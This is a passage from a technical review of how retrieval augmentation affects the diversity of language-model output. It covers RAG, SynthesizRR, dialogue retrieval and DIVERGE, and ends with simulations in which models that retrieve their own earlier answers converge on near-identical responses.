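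The search could also make the loop worse. A chunk that repeats one sentence tends to match other repetitive text, such as song lyrics, forum signatures or badly extracted web pages. RETRO then conditions on the text that followed those passages, which is often repetitive too. Wang, Song and colleagues raise a related concern about kNN-LM. Language models can sometimes recover after writing something odd, because recent text affects their predictions more than distant mistakes do. Retrieval might prevent this recovery by finding contexts that resemble the mistake and raising the probability of words that continue it.

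No one has tested this for repetition, but Wang, Ping and colleagues found the same kind of feedback with toxic language. The chance that the model wrote something toxic at least once was 37% without retrieval and about 40% when RETRO retrieved from its training text. The increase was largest when the prompt was itself toxic, and they think this was because such prompts led RETRO to retrieve toxic passages. When they switched the database to Wikipedia, the figure dropped to 35%. A similar experiment for loops would compare a database of unfiltered web pages with one that leaves out repetitive pages.

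## Trials of retrieval in question writing, dialogue and synthetic datasets

Retrieval increases variety most clearly when every output in a set has its own source. A model that writes thousands of quiz clues or product reviews tends to reuse the same phrases, but a different document for each one supplies different names and facts. The gains in these trials are much larger than those from RETRO or kNN-LM. However, part of the gain comes from copied wording, and in one experiment randomly chosen documents gave as much variety as retrieved ones.

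### Quiz clues and search questions

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and gave the ten best matches to BART, a text-generating model with 406 million parameters. They trained BART with and without retrieval to write clues for given answers from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and, separately, to answer search-engine queries from the MS MARCO collection.

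The table shows distinct-3, the share of distinct trigrams. RAG-Token and RAG-Sequence are two ways of combining the passages.

| System | Jeopardy clues | MS MARCO answers |
|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 32.4% | 70.7% |
| RAG-Token | 46.8% | 77.8% |
| RAG-Sequence | 53.8% | 83.5% |
| Human text | 90.0% | 89.6% |

RAG-Sequence closed 37% of the gap in lexical diversity between BART and human writers on the clues and 68% on the answers. A clue is usually one sentence, so most of the repetition on that task must be between clues.

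Pooled scores like these also rise when outputs get shorter, and Lewis and colleagues do not report lengths. The vocabulary curve that Schaffelder and Gatt fitted for GPT-4o allows a rough estimate of this effect. If trigrams followed that curve, length alone could explain the Jeopardy gain only if RAG-Sequence's clues were less than a third as long as BART's. On MS MARCO, answers about 30% shorter would be enough. The actual reductions would have to be larger, because new trigrams run out more slowly than new words. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the Jeopardy result, but it could explain part of the MS MARCO result.

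All the systems used beam search, which favours stock phrases. Random sampling would probably have raised BART's score too, and the trial does not show how much of retrieval's advantage would have remained.

### Why separate sources vary the wording

RAG-Sequence works out how probable the whole text is with each passage, then averages the results:

P(text) = sum over passages of P(passage) × P(text | passage)

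RAG-Token averages over the passages at every token:

P(text) = product over tokens of [sum over passages of P(passage) × P(token | passage, text so far)]

Suppose the search returns two equally weighted passages about Ernest Hemingway, each with its own book title and date. Given either passage, the model has a 90% chance of using that passage's title and, independently, a 90% chance of using its date. Otherwise, it uses the other passage's. RAG-Sequence gives a 41% probability to a clue with both facts from the first passage and 9% to a clue with the first title and the second date. RAG-Token gives each clue 25%. RAG-Sequence therefore tends to follow one passage, while RAG-Token mixes them more freely.

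RAG-Token's text may be less diverse because the system averages ten predictions at every token, which could favour words that suit all the passages, such as "this author", over words specific to one. Lewis and colleagues did not test this explanation. RAG-Token scored slightly higher than the more varied system on their automatic measure of clue quality.

Without retrieval, BART writes a clue from little more than a name, and when it lacks the facts, it may repeat what it has already written. Given *The Divine Comedy*, BART listed the poem's parts as "the Inferno, the Purgatorio & the Purgatorio", while RAG-Sequence named all three correctly. People compared 452 pairs of clues and judged RAG-Token's clue more specific in 37% of them and BART's in 17%.

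If the variety comes from the retrieved passages, it should disappear when every input gets the same passages. Lewis and colleagues saw something close to this in early tests on story writing. The search component learned to return the same documents for every prompt, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART.

### Training data written from documents

Developers often use a large model to write training data for a small classifier. They usually send the same prompt thousands of times, with a label and some human examples, and sample a new text each time. Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SYNTHESIZRR*, instead gave each text its own document:

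1. They used 50 to 100 human examples per label as search queries.
2. For each query, they retrieved dozens of documents and discarded those that were too different from the query or almost identical to it.
3. They had a model rewrite each document as the kind of text they needed, for example by turning a product description into a customer review.

The main comparison tested SynthesizRR against a repeated prompt on six tasks, using Llama 2 Chat 13B and nucleus sampling for both. The Self-BLEU of SynthesizRR's texts was close to that of human texts at every n-gram length, while texts from the repeated prompt overlapped much more. The two methods also differed greatly in the number of different names in 8,000 product reviews.

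| Source of the reviews | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 3,943 | 3,952 |
| Repeated prompt | 480 | 400 |
| SynthesizRR | 2,718 | 1,528 |

Divekar and Durrett also compared SynthesizRR with datasets from earlier methods, using 6,000 texts from each. Self-BLEU is on a scale of 0 to 100 here. Entity entropy is higher when the texts mention many different names about equally often.

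| Method | News: Self-BLEU | News: entity entropy | Film reviews: Self-BLEU | Film reviews: entity entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 17.1 | 6.6 | 27.9 | 7.5 |
| AttrPrompt, no retrieval | 39.8 | 6.0 | – | – |
| S3, no retrieval | – | – | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| SunGen, no retrieval | – | – | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| SynthesizRR, Llama 2 | 34.2 | 7.2 | 62.9 | 5.7 |
| SynthesizRR, Claude Instant | 23.7 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 5.9 |

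These methods used different models, so the table does not isolate the effect of retrieval. On film reviews, SynthesizRR with Llama 2 did no better than S3, but switching to Claude Instant lowered its Self-BLEU by 25 points.

SunGen's result weakens the case for retrieval the most. SunGen prompted GPT-2 XL to invent a film title and then review that film, and the reviews shared less wording with one another than human reviews did. Divekar and Durrett suggest that the invented title plays a similar role to a retrieved document. Apparently, using a different prompt for each output can vary the phrasing without any search. SunGen's low entity entropy suggests that it did less to vary the names, and the older model may also have produced some noise.

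Another test replaced the retrieved news articles with random ones from the same collection.

| Articles | News topics: Self-BLEU | News topics: classifier accuracy | Political bias: Self-BLEU | Political bias: classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 23 | 85% | 35 | 79% |
| Random | 22 | 36% | 25 | 79% |

Random articles gave at least as much variety as retrieved ones, so the variety came from using a different article for each text, not from the search. Relevance still affected whether the data were useful. The topic classifier's accuracy collapsed with random articles, because an article about football is a poor basis for a text labelled "business". Political bias, by contrast, is partly a matter of tone, which the model could add to almost any article.

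Greater variety improved the classifiers only a little. When both methods included human examples in the prompt, classifiers trained on SynthesizRR's texts averaged 81.4% over the six tasks, compared with 80.1% for the repeated prompt. Training directly on the small set of human examples gave 80.3%, and training on the full human datasets gave 89.4%. Without examples in the prompt, the averages were 77.3% and 65.3%, but SynthesizRR still had the help of human examples as search queries, which the other method lacked.

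Wrong labels may have offset some of the benefit. A reference classifier agreed with the intended product category for 72% of SynthesizRR's reviews, compared with 88% of those from the repeated prompt and 85% of human reviews. The reviews from the repeated prompt were easier to classify partly because they were so similar.

### Dialogue

Chatbots that write their own replies often produce bland ones, while those that select a human reply from a collection cannot adapt it to the conversation. In *Retrieve and Refine*, Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018) combined the two approaches. Their system retrieved a line from earlier conversations and added it to the input of a small neural network, which then wrote the reply.

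The network made little use of the retrieved line, so the researchers removed some of its other input to make it rely on the line more. They then added a rule that replaced the network's reply with the retrieved line whenever the reply shared more than 60% of its words with that line. In the table, rare words are those with a frequency below 100, and the last column shows ratings from people who chatted with each system.

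| System | Replies sharing over 80% of words with the retrieved line | Rare words | Engagingness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3% | 0.4% | 2.70 |
| Retrieval | 8% | 1.1% | 2.94 |
| Retrieval, less other input | 42% | 1.7% | 3.50 |
| Same, with the copying rule | 53% | 2.3% | 3.80 |
| Retrieved line alone | – | 4.0% | 3.66 |
| Human replies | – | 3.0% | – |

Copying can explain almost all of the increase in rare words. With the copying rule, 53% of the replies were copies. If those contained rare words at the usual rate for retrieved lines, they would contribute 2.1 percentage points of the overall 2.3% rate. The other replies would then have a rate of about 0.4%, the same as the network without retrieval. For words with a frequency below 1,000, the same calculation gives about 5.9% for the other replies, compared with 5.8% without retrieval. Both calculations assume that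 the copied lines were typical of all retrieved lines, but the results are close enough to the rates without retrieval to suggest that the network's own writing hardly changed.

Users still benefited, because a well-chosen line written by a person can be a good reply. When judges compared individual replies and had a preference, they chose the system with the copying rule over the one without retrieval 53.7% of the time. This advantage is smaller than the engagingness ratings suggest.

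Weston and colleagues did not report distinct-n, and their count of rare words does not show how often phrases recur. Two years later, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) still found that larger models reduced dull and repetitive replies but did not eliminate them. It also proposed retrieval as a remedy, giving the generator either a retrieved reply or facts, and noted that the generator must learn when to copy.

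### Long answers to questions

Retrieval can also affect repetition within a single answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, gave models 271 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They supplied three or four short extracts with each question, either relevant ones or ones taken from another question. They calculated Self-BLEU within each answer, so a higher score means more repetition within that answer.

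| Model | No documents | Relevant documents | Documents for another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 (219 words) | 0.62 (185 words) | 0.68 (183 words) |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 (480 words) | 0.73 (325 words) | 0.11 (37 words) |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.51 (113 words) | 0.55 (145 words) | 0.53 (121 words) |

Human answers scored 0.49 and averaged 119 words. With documents for another question, GPT-4 often declined to answer, which explains its very low score.

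Irrelevant documents shortened GPT-3.5's answers as much as relevant ones did, but lowered Self-BLEU by only 0.03, compared with 0.09 for relevant documents. About two thirds of the reduction therefore seems to depend on relevant content rather than on length. The GPT-4 results don't allow this comparison. Its answers became a third shorter with relevant documents, so length may account for much of its smaller reduction in Self-BLEU.

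Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama, became more repetitive when given relevant documents. Its answers also became longer, which tends to raise Self-BLEU, the measure of repetition. But length doesn't explain every difference between models. Text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, wrote longer answers with documents but repeated itself less, and its Self-BLEU fell from 0.55 to 0.51. GPT-J's answers stayed the same length, but its score rose from 0.53 to 0.57. Two of the three Llama models showed no change. Chen and colleagues did not establish why the same documents reduced repetition in one model and increased it in others.

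### How much of the variety is copied

Copying is the main alternative explanation for these gains, because copied human phrases can raise diversity scores without making the model's own sentences more varied.

If copied trigrams are as varied as human text (90%) and the rest are as repetitive as BART's (32.4%), RAG-Sequence would need to copy 37% of the trigrams in its Jeopardy clues to reach its score of 53.8%. That much copying is plausible because clues are short and full of names and titles. Lewis and colleagues did not measure the overlap between clues and passages, so the explanation remains untested.

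The other trials give indirect evidence. Divekar and Durrett found that adding examples to the prompt did not consistently change Self-BLEU. They suggest this is because each text stays close to the n-grams of its source document. Chen and colleagues had annotators check answers against relevant documents. When GPT-3.5 was given the documents, they supported 85% of its sentences, compared with 22% when it was not. Supported sentences include paraphrases, so these figures measure borrowed content more than borrowed wording.

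In his doctoral thesis, *CONTINUALLY SELF-IMPROVING AI*, Yang (2026) directly measured how much synthetic text overlaps with its source. His method, EntiGraph, extracts the people, places and ideas from a document and asks a model to explain how two or three of them are related. Using GPT-4 Turbo, he turned 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books into 455 million tokens of new text. He compared this method with asking for paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of n-grams in the new text that also occur in its source, for 100 documents.

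| Method | 2-grams | 4-grams | 8-grams | 16-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 23.40 | 3.66 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 21.35 | 3.04 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

Many of the shared 2-grams are probably ordinary pairs such as "of the", which would also occur in an unrelated article. Longer shared runs are better evidence of copying, and they are rare, so a model can write a lot of text based on a source while using mostly its own wording. If RAG-Sequence had copied at EntiGraph's rate, between 4% and 23% of its trigrams would have come from the passages, too few to explain the Jeopardy gain.

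That comparison is rough because the two systems had very different models and tasks. Yang also supplied the documents directly, without a search, and did not test the model without them. He treats low overlap with the source as a sign of lexical diversity, but texts that share no phrases with their source can still resemble each other, for example by all beginning in the same way.

### Variety without the source's wording

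No published trial seems to have repeated Lewis and colleagues' comparison using a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *METASYNTH* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to write documents about finance and biomedicine. One copy of the model coordinated the work and assigned other copies tasks such as writing and checking for similarity.

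They compared three ways of generating documents. In the first, the model chose topics by inventing keywords. In the second, software searched for real web pages that resembled existing documents but covered a different topic, and the model extracted keywords from those pages. The writer then worked from the keywords, which left little opportunity to copy whole phrases. The third method gave the model a fixed prompt with five randomly chosen web pages as examples and an instruction to make each document different from its earlier ones. The table gives compression ratios, where lower means less repetition. All the texts had similar lengths.

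| Method | Finance | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt with five real web pages | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| Keywords invented by the model | 3.44 | 3.15 |
| Keywords from retrieved web pages | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| Real web pages | 2.74 | 2.67 |

Keywords from retrieved pages closed 42% of the gap in variety between invented keywords and real pages in finance, and 18% in biomedicine. This suggests that retrieval can increase variety without supplying the wording. Part of the improvement may come from requiring each new page to cover a different topic, since the invented keywords had no such requirement. The measures also disagreed in places. In finance, documents written from invented keywords were slightly further apart in meaning, on average, than those written from retrieved keywords.

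The fixed prompt produced the least varied text, even though it was the only method that showed the writing model complete human texts. Those texts did not guarantee variety, but they may not have caused the repetition, because the fixed prompt also lacked the other methods' division of work and similarity checks. Riaz and colleagues observe that financial texts written from similar prompts often open with phrases such as "In today's ever-changing financial landscape".

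## Diversity of answers from current models with search

Giving each text its own source makes a set of texts more varied, but a chatbot with search often retrieves the same pages when many people ask it the same question. Two recent studies tested whether retrieved passages still make the answers more varied. They reached opposite conclusions, partly because only one of them used different passages for different answers.

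### Answers without search

Models without access to outside documents tend to repeat each other as well as themselves. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same request and found an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two closely related Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. Asking several models is therefore an unreliable way to get different ideas.

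Answers from different models differ more in wording than in content. Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests. They put every measure on a scale where 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers from the whole collection. Embedding similarity, which compares meaning, was 0.91, while BLEU, which compares wording, was 0.34.

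Individual models have also become more repetitive. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content and style. The similarity between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures, increasing on 17. But answers from different models became less similar on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

The usual explanation is post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) summarises the argument that people who rate answers tend to reward typical ones, and that training on their ratings therefore concentrates probability on answers that were already common. Qiu and colleagues offer indirect support from two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The average distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after training on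 preferences. This shows the two models converging, but it is not direct evidence that either model's own answers became less varied.

Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their metaphor test with several versions of the request, such as one telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective versions, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas, adjusted for how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

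### Counting claims with Hill–Shannon diversity

That adjusted count is called Hill–Shannon diversity, and ecologists use it to compare the variety of species in different places. If pᵢ is the share of item i, the formula is:

Hill–Shannon diversity = exp(−sum over items of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic. If each accounts for a quarter of the total, the diversity is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the diversity is 2.56, so the answers are about as varied as answers with two or three equally common claims. The diversity score is easier to interpret than a similarity score because it doubles when the effective number of claims doubles.

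*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 27 models, the newest being GPT-5. The study combined 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, with 200 ways of asking for information, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered all 31,000 requests both from memory and with retrieved text, which produced about 1.7 million answers. Another model split these into 70 million claims, and software grouped two claims together only if each implied the other.

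Comparing equal numbers of claims would be unfair to the more varied system, because more of its rare claims would still be missing from the sample. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the probability that the next claim would belong to a group already in the sample:

coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups with a single claim and f₂ is the number with exactly two. A sample of 100 claims with 20 single-claim groups and 10 two-claim groups has a coverage of 0.80. The researchers reduced the larger samples until the coverage matched.

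The retrieval test used the top 20 Google results for each topic. Paragraphs from those pages were matched to each request, the ranking of the more relevant ones was shuffled, and the model was then given up to 1,000 tokens of text. Two requests about the same topic could therefore come with different passages.

Retrieval raised average diversity by 70%, from about 940 to about 1,600, with an estimated gain of 656 (margin of error ±34). Ordinary web search results were still more diverse. Claims in the top 40 results had a diversity of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample was less complete than the model samples.

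Retrieval helped more when its sources were more varied. Wright and colleagues divided the topics into 13 groups, one for each of 12 countries and one for general topics. The correlation between the diversity of a group's search results and its gain from retrieval was 0.73. With only 13 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.91, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain. They ran the searches from the United States, which may explain why topics about some other countries gained less. They warn that the benefit could disappear if machine-written text dominates the sources.

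Some of the gain may come from the added detail that retrieved text tends to supply. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse is not true, so the software would count them as two different claims. When Wright and colleagues scored the same answers by embedding similarity instead, retrieval made no difference. They argue that embeddings are too coarse, since the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its negation have a similarity of 0.94.

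Wright and colleagues also found that newer models generally produced more diverse claims, with Qwen as the exception. This may be compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models have become more repetitive, because Wright and colleagues worded every request on a topic differently, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request. A model may respond more to changes in the prompt and still repeat itself when the prompt stays the same.

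### The same question ten times

Hu and colleagues tested retrieval by asking four models from 2025 the same 200 questions ten times each, at a temperature of 1. They took 100 questions from Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues' collection, and 100 from IssueBench, which covers political and social issues. For standard RAG, the software searched the web for the question and gave the model the five best passages. Because the question never changed, the model had essentially the same sources for all ten answers.

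Both measures of diversity are based on embeddings. Semantic diversity is the average distance between pairs of answers. For coverage diversity, a model extracts the claims from all ten answers, and software discards any claim that is too similar to one it has already kept. The score is the share of claims that remain. In the table, "shuffled" means the passages were in random order.

| Questions and model | Semantic: no search | Semantic: RAG | Semantic: RAG, shuffled | Coverage: no search | Coverage: RAG | Coverage: RAG, shuffled |
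|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-5-mini | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.116 | 0.510 | 0.467 | 0.487 |
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-5.1 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Infinity-Chat, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.109 | 0.448 | 0.383 | 0.420 |
| Infinity-Chat, Qwen3-235B | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.106 | 0.317 | 0.331 | 0.386 |
| IssueBench, GPT-5-mini | 0.137 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.394 | 0.433 |
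| IssueBench, GPT-5.1 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 0.427 | 0.403 | 0.420 |
| IssueBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.191 | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.480 | 0.344 | 0.413 |
| IssueBench, Qwen3-235B | 0.172 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.347 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that standard RAG makes answers less diverse. The scores clearly support this for the two open models, whose semantic diversity fell by 36% to 49%. Semantic diversity changed little for the two GPT-5 models, with results ranging from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. Coverage diversity fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose slightly for Qwen3-235B on both sets of questions.

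Their headline score is less useful here because it combines diversity with answer quality. Even so, it does not fall with search for every model. GPT-5.1's score on Infinity-Chat, calculated using semantic diversity, rose from 0.094 without search to 0.148 with standard RAG.

Longer answers probably do not explain the drop in coverage diversity. With retrieval, the cost of the text generated by the GPT-5 models fell by almost two thirds, which suggests that their answers were shorter. Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, which tends to raise the share that are distinct, just as shorter texts tend to have a higher distinct-1.

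Two variants of RAG made the passages within each prompt more varied, one by choosing passages that differed from each other and the other by searching with several versions of the question. On average, both left semantic diversity close to the level of standard RAG. These methods do not by themselves give each answer a different set of passages.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of passages can greatly affect how many facts a set of answers covers. Suppose a search finds 20 passages with one useful fact each, and the model uses five passages per answer. If all ten answers use the same five passages, they can contain at most five of the facts. If each answer instead uses five chosen at random, the ten answers would cover about 19 of the 20 facts on average (20 × (1 − 0.75^10) ≈ 18.9).

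Hu and colleagues' study was closer to the first case, and Wright and colleagues' to the second. The shuffled version of RAG is a partial test of this explanation. It scored higher than standard RAG on both measures in all eight comparisons. On average, it restored coverage diversity almost to its level without search (0.42 compared with 0.43) and recovered about 70% of the lost semantic diversity. With shuffling, semantic diversity was 10% to 24% higher than without search for the GPT-5 models, but still lower for the open models.

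The test is only partial. Hu and colleagues shuffled the passages to counter models' tendency to favour certain positions in the prompt, so the shuffling probably changed the order more than the content. In Wright and colleagues' study, shuffling also changed which paragraphs fitted within the 1,000-token limit. A full test would ask the same question repeatedly, with different passages each time, and count the claims by both methods.

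The studies also define a claim differently. Wright and colleagues counted every statement about the topic. Hu and colleagues counted only complete answers to the question and told the extracting model to ignore supporting facts and examples. If ten answers all advised an experienced web developer to contribute to open-source projects, but each supported the advice with different facts, Hu and colleagues would count one claim and Wright and colleagues would count many. Both results could therefore be correct if retrieval varies the supporting facts but not the main advice.

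### A new search for each viewpoint

Hu and colleagues designed a method, also called DIVERGE, that gives each answer its own search. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes an ordinary RAG answer and lists the viewpoints in it.
2. It chooses a viewpoint that earlier answers have not covered and writes a search query for it.
3. The software searches the web and selects passages that are relevant but differ from each other and from those it used before.
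4. The model writes an answer from that viewpoint and revises it so that it still addresses the original question.
5. The process returns to the second step until there are ten answers.

The table compares this method with others, averaging the published scores over the four models and two question sets. A language model rated quality from 1 to 5.

| Method | Search | Semantic diversity | Coverage diversity | Quality |
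|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt ten times | No | 0.14 | 0.43 | 4.41 |
| Ask for another answer each time | No | 0.19 | 0.59 | 4.35 |
| Ask for ten answers in one list | No | 0.41 | 0.83 | 3.63 |
| Ask for ten answers with their probabilities | No | 0.40 | 0.81 | 3.86 |
| Standard RAG | Yes | 0.10 | 0.39 | 4.30 |
| DIVERGE | Yes | 0.29 | 0.81 | 4.32 |

Compared with repeating the prompt, DIVERGE roughly doubled both kinds of diversity and lowered quality by about 2%. Asking for all ten answers at once, without search, produced at least as much diversity but noticeably worse answers.

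Without search, asking for another answer each time, with the earlier ones still in the conversation, achieved about a third of DIVERGE's gain in semantic diversity and over 40% of its gain in coverage diversity, so not all of DIVERGE's gain comes from retrieval. Adding search to this method did not help. In a test that apparently used GPT-5-mini on Infinity-Chat, semantic diversity was 0.176 without search and 0.172 with it, and coverage diversity fell from 0.667 to 0.609.

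Hu and colleagues also removed the search from DIVERGE and found that quality dropped, which lowered the combined score. Explicitly choosing a new viewpoint may therefore produce much of the variety, while the search keeps unusual viewpoints grounded in evidence. Ten answers cost about 17.5 cents with DIVERGE, compared with 12 cents for repeated sampling without search. When the researchers ran one request at a time, DIVERGE took about 31 minutes instead of five and a half, mostly because of the web searches.

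### When the passages repeat each other

A search can return several pages with nearly the same text, such as copies of one press release, which give the model little more material than a single page would. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models could not answer from memory. They gave each model up to five documents and had another model check its answers. Every document contained enough information for GPT-4o to answer the question correctly.

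| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Gemma 3 12B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five identical copies | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of one document | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different types | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases added nothing for these two models, while five separate documents of different types helped considerably. Ross and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety of document types, which included news, blogs and encyclopaedia articles. But some types were much easier for the models to use. Given a single encyclopaedia article, the Llama model answered 84.6% of a somewhat different set of questions correctly, and Gemma answered 82.4%. Since every set of five documents included an encyclopaedia article, that article alone could explain much of the gain.

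The experiment measured correctness on questions with one right answer, so it does not show whether varied documents make answers more varied. It does suggest that the number of retrieved passages is a poor measure of how much usable material the model has. Paraphrases count as varied when diversity is measured by wording, but they helped the models no more than exact copies did.

Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that choosing more varied passages made the passages less relevant and the answers worse when the search results contained few near-duplicates. It helped when there were many near-duplicates and the question required several pieces of evidence. One such question required an article on the 1925 Birthday Honours and another on George V. An ordinary search returned the honours lists for five different years but not the article on George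 V.

Brouillette and colleagues recommend diversifying the retrieved passages only when the effective number of distinct passages is smaller than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. Their rule is meant to produce one good answer. Someone who wants ten different answers might accept less relevant passages if the answers do not get too much worse.

### From varied claims to varied wording

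Claim diversity and lexical diversity can change independently. "The festival plays a vital role in the town's culture" and "The railway plays a vital role in the region's economy" are different claims that share a stock phrase. Wright and colleagues grouped rewordings of the same claim together, so a model that only changed its phrasing would not score higher on their measure. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues counted repeated phrases.

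Diversity of claims and diversity of wording are related. New claims usually bring new names, dates and other content words, and in Qiu and colleagues' study, answers that people rated as similar in meaning tended to share more wording. Since retrieval increased claim diversity by 70%, it probably also varied the content words, at least when both the requests and the passages differed. The increase is weak evidence that the answers relied less on stock phrases, because a model can fit new facts into the same sentence patterns.

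## Simulations of models retrieving machine-written text

Wright and colleagues warned that retrieval's benefit to diversity could disappear if machine-written text dominated the sources. Simulations support this in an extreme case. When a model keeps retrieving articles based on its own earlier answers, its new answers usually become nearly identical. It is much less clear whether this is happening on the web, where people also keep writing and machine-written text comes from many models.

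### Feeding a model its own answers

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. Each simulation took one question and repeated three steps:

1. The model read the question and the references, in random order, and wrote ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. It expanded one or more of those answers into online articles without changing their content.
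3. The software added the articles to the references, or replaced references with them, for the next round.

The researchers tried three versions of the last step:

- **Replace All** swapped every reference for an article based on an answer from the previous round. It ran for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One** swapped one original reference per round, so none remained by round 10. It ran for 20 rounds.
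- **Search** added one article per round to a pool that kept all the originals, then retrieved the ten most relevant chunks of text. It ran for 30 rounds.

One question was about the best streamers on the video platform Twitch. At first, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. By the fifth round of Replace One, all ten answers named the same streamers, including xQc but not Ninja, who had been a frequent choice at the start. Nine separate runs ended with different sets of names, so chance partly determines which names remain.

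### How often the answers collapsed

For comparison questions like this one, Druck and Smith counted a collapse when all ten answers named the same things. They also used "editorial" questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For these, they counted a collapse when GPT-5.2 checked ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers and classified all ten as paraphrases.

By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse, while about 8% met the definition in the first round. The table shows both percentages for each test.

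| Variant and model | Comparison questions, start → end | Editorial questions, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |

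The Search results matter most because the new articles competed with the originals for a place in the prompt. In one Search experiment with GPT-5.2, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. Diversity did not collapse in control runs without model-written articles, so repeated sampling alone does not explain the change.

The test for editorial questions is somewhat lenient. If 41 of the 45 pairs were paraphrases, a random check of ten pairs would still find only paraphrases about 35% of the time. The test for comparison questions is stricter and depends less on GPT-5.2's judgement, although GPT-5.2 also extracted the names. This stricter test can miss answers that have become much more alike but still differ by one name. That may be partly why questions whose first answers contained more names collapsed less often, since a longer list has more chances to differ.

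The choice of questions limits how widely the results apply. Druck and Smith left out factual questions, whose answers should agree, and about three quarters of the simulations used comparison questions. Companies care about comparison questions because the answers recommend products and brands. Both researchers work at Graphite, which the news outlet KVIA describes as "an AI search agency", so their employer has a commercial interest in the subject.

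### Why collapse comes so quickly

Chance alone would reduce variety more slowly than Replace All did. Suppose five of ten references mention a certain streamer, and each new answer has a 50% chance of doing so. Two answers then disagree about that streamer half the time. If ten such answers become the next ten references, and the chance of a mention always matches the share of references, the expected disagreement falls by a tenth per round. After nine replacements, 39% of the original disagreement would remain. In Replace All, 88% of comparison questions had no disagreement about any name after nine replacements.

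Models speed up this process. Druck and Smith found that names generally appeared in more answers than references, and that the number of answers mentioning a name levelled off once about five of ten references included it. A name that reaches half the references may therefore become close to permanent.

Even a single self-written article had a large effect. By the second round, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed in Replace One, which had swapped only one reference, compared with 28.7% in Replace All. The effect resembles self-reinforcement within one text, except that the earlier wording returns through the references.

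Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also reduce variety, a process called model collapse. Sampling error contributes to both problems. Druck and Smith give the example of reweighting a die according to its last ten rolls. A fair die has a 16% chance of producing no 2 in ten rolls, after which the reweighted die could never produce one. Retrieval uses a much smaller sample than training, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so better sources could restore the variety. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which keeping the data from all earlier rounds prevented model collapse. The Search variant also kept its originals, but the model received only the ten chunks retrieved each time. Using several models can also slow model collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) retrained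 groups of 1 to 16 small models on their pooled output. A single model predicted human text best for the first few rounds, but groups of four did best on average over ten rounds.

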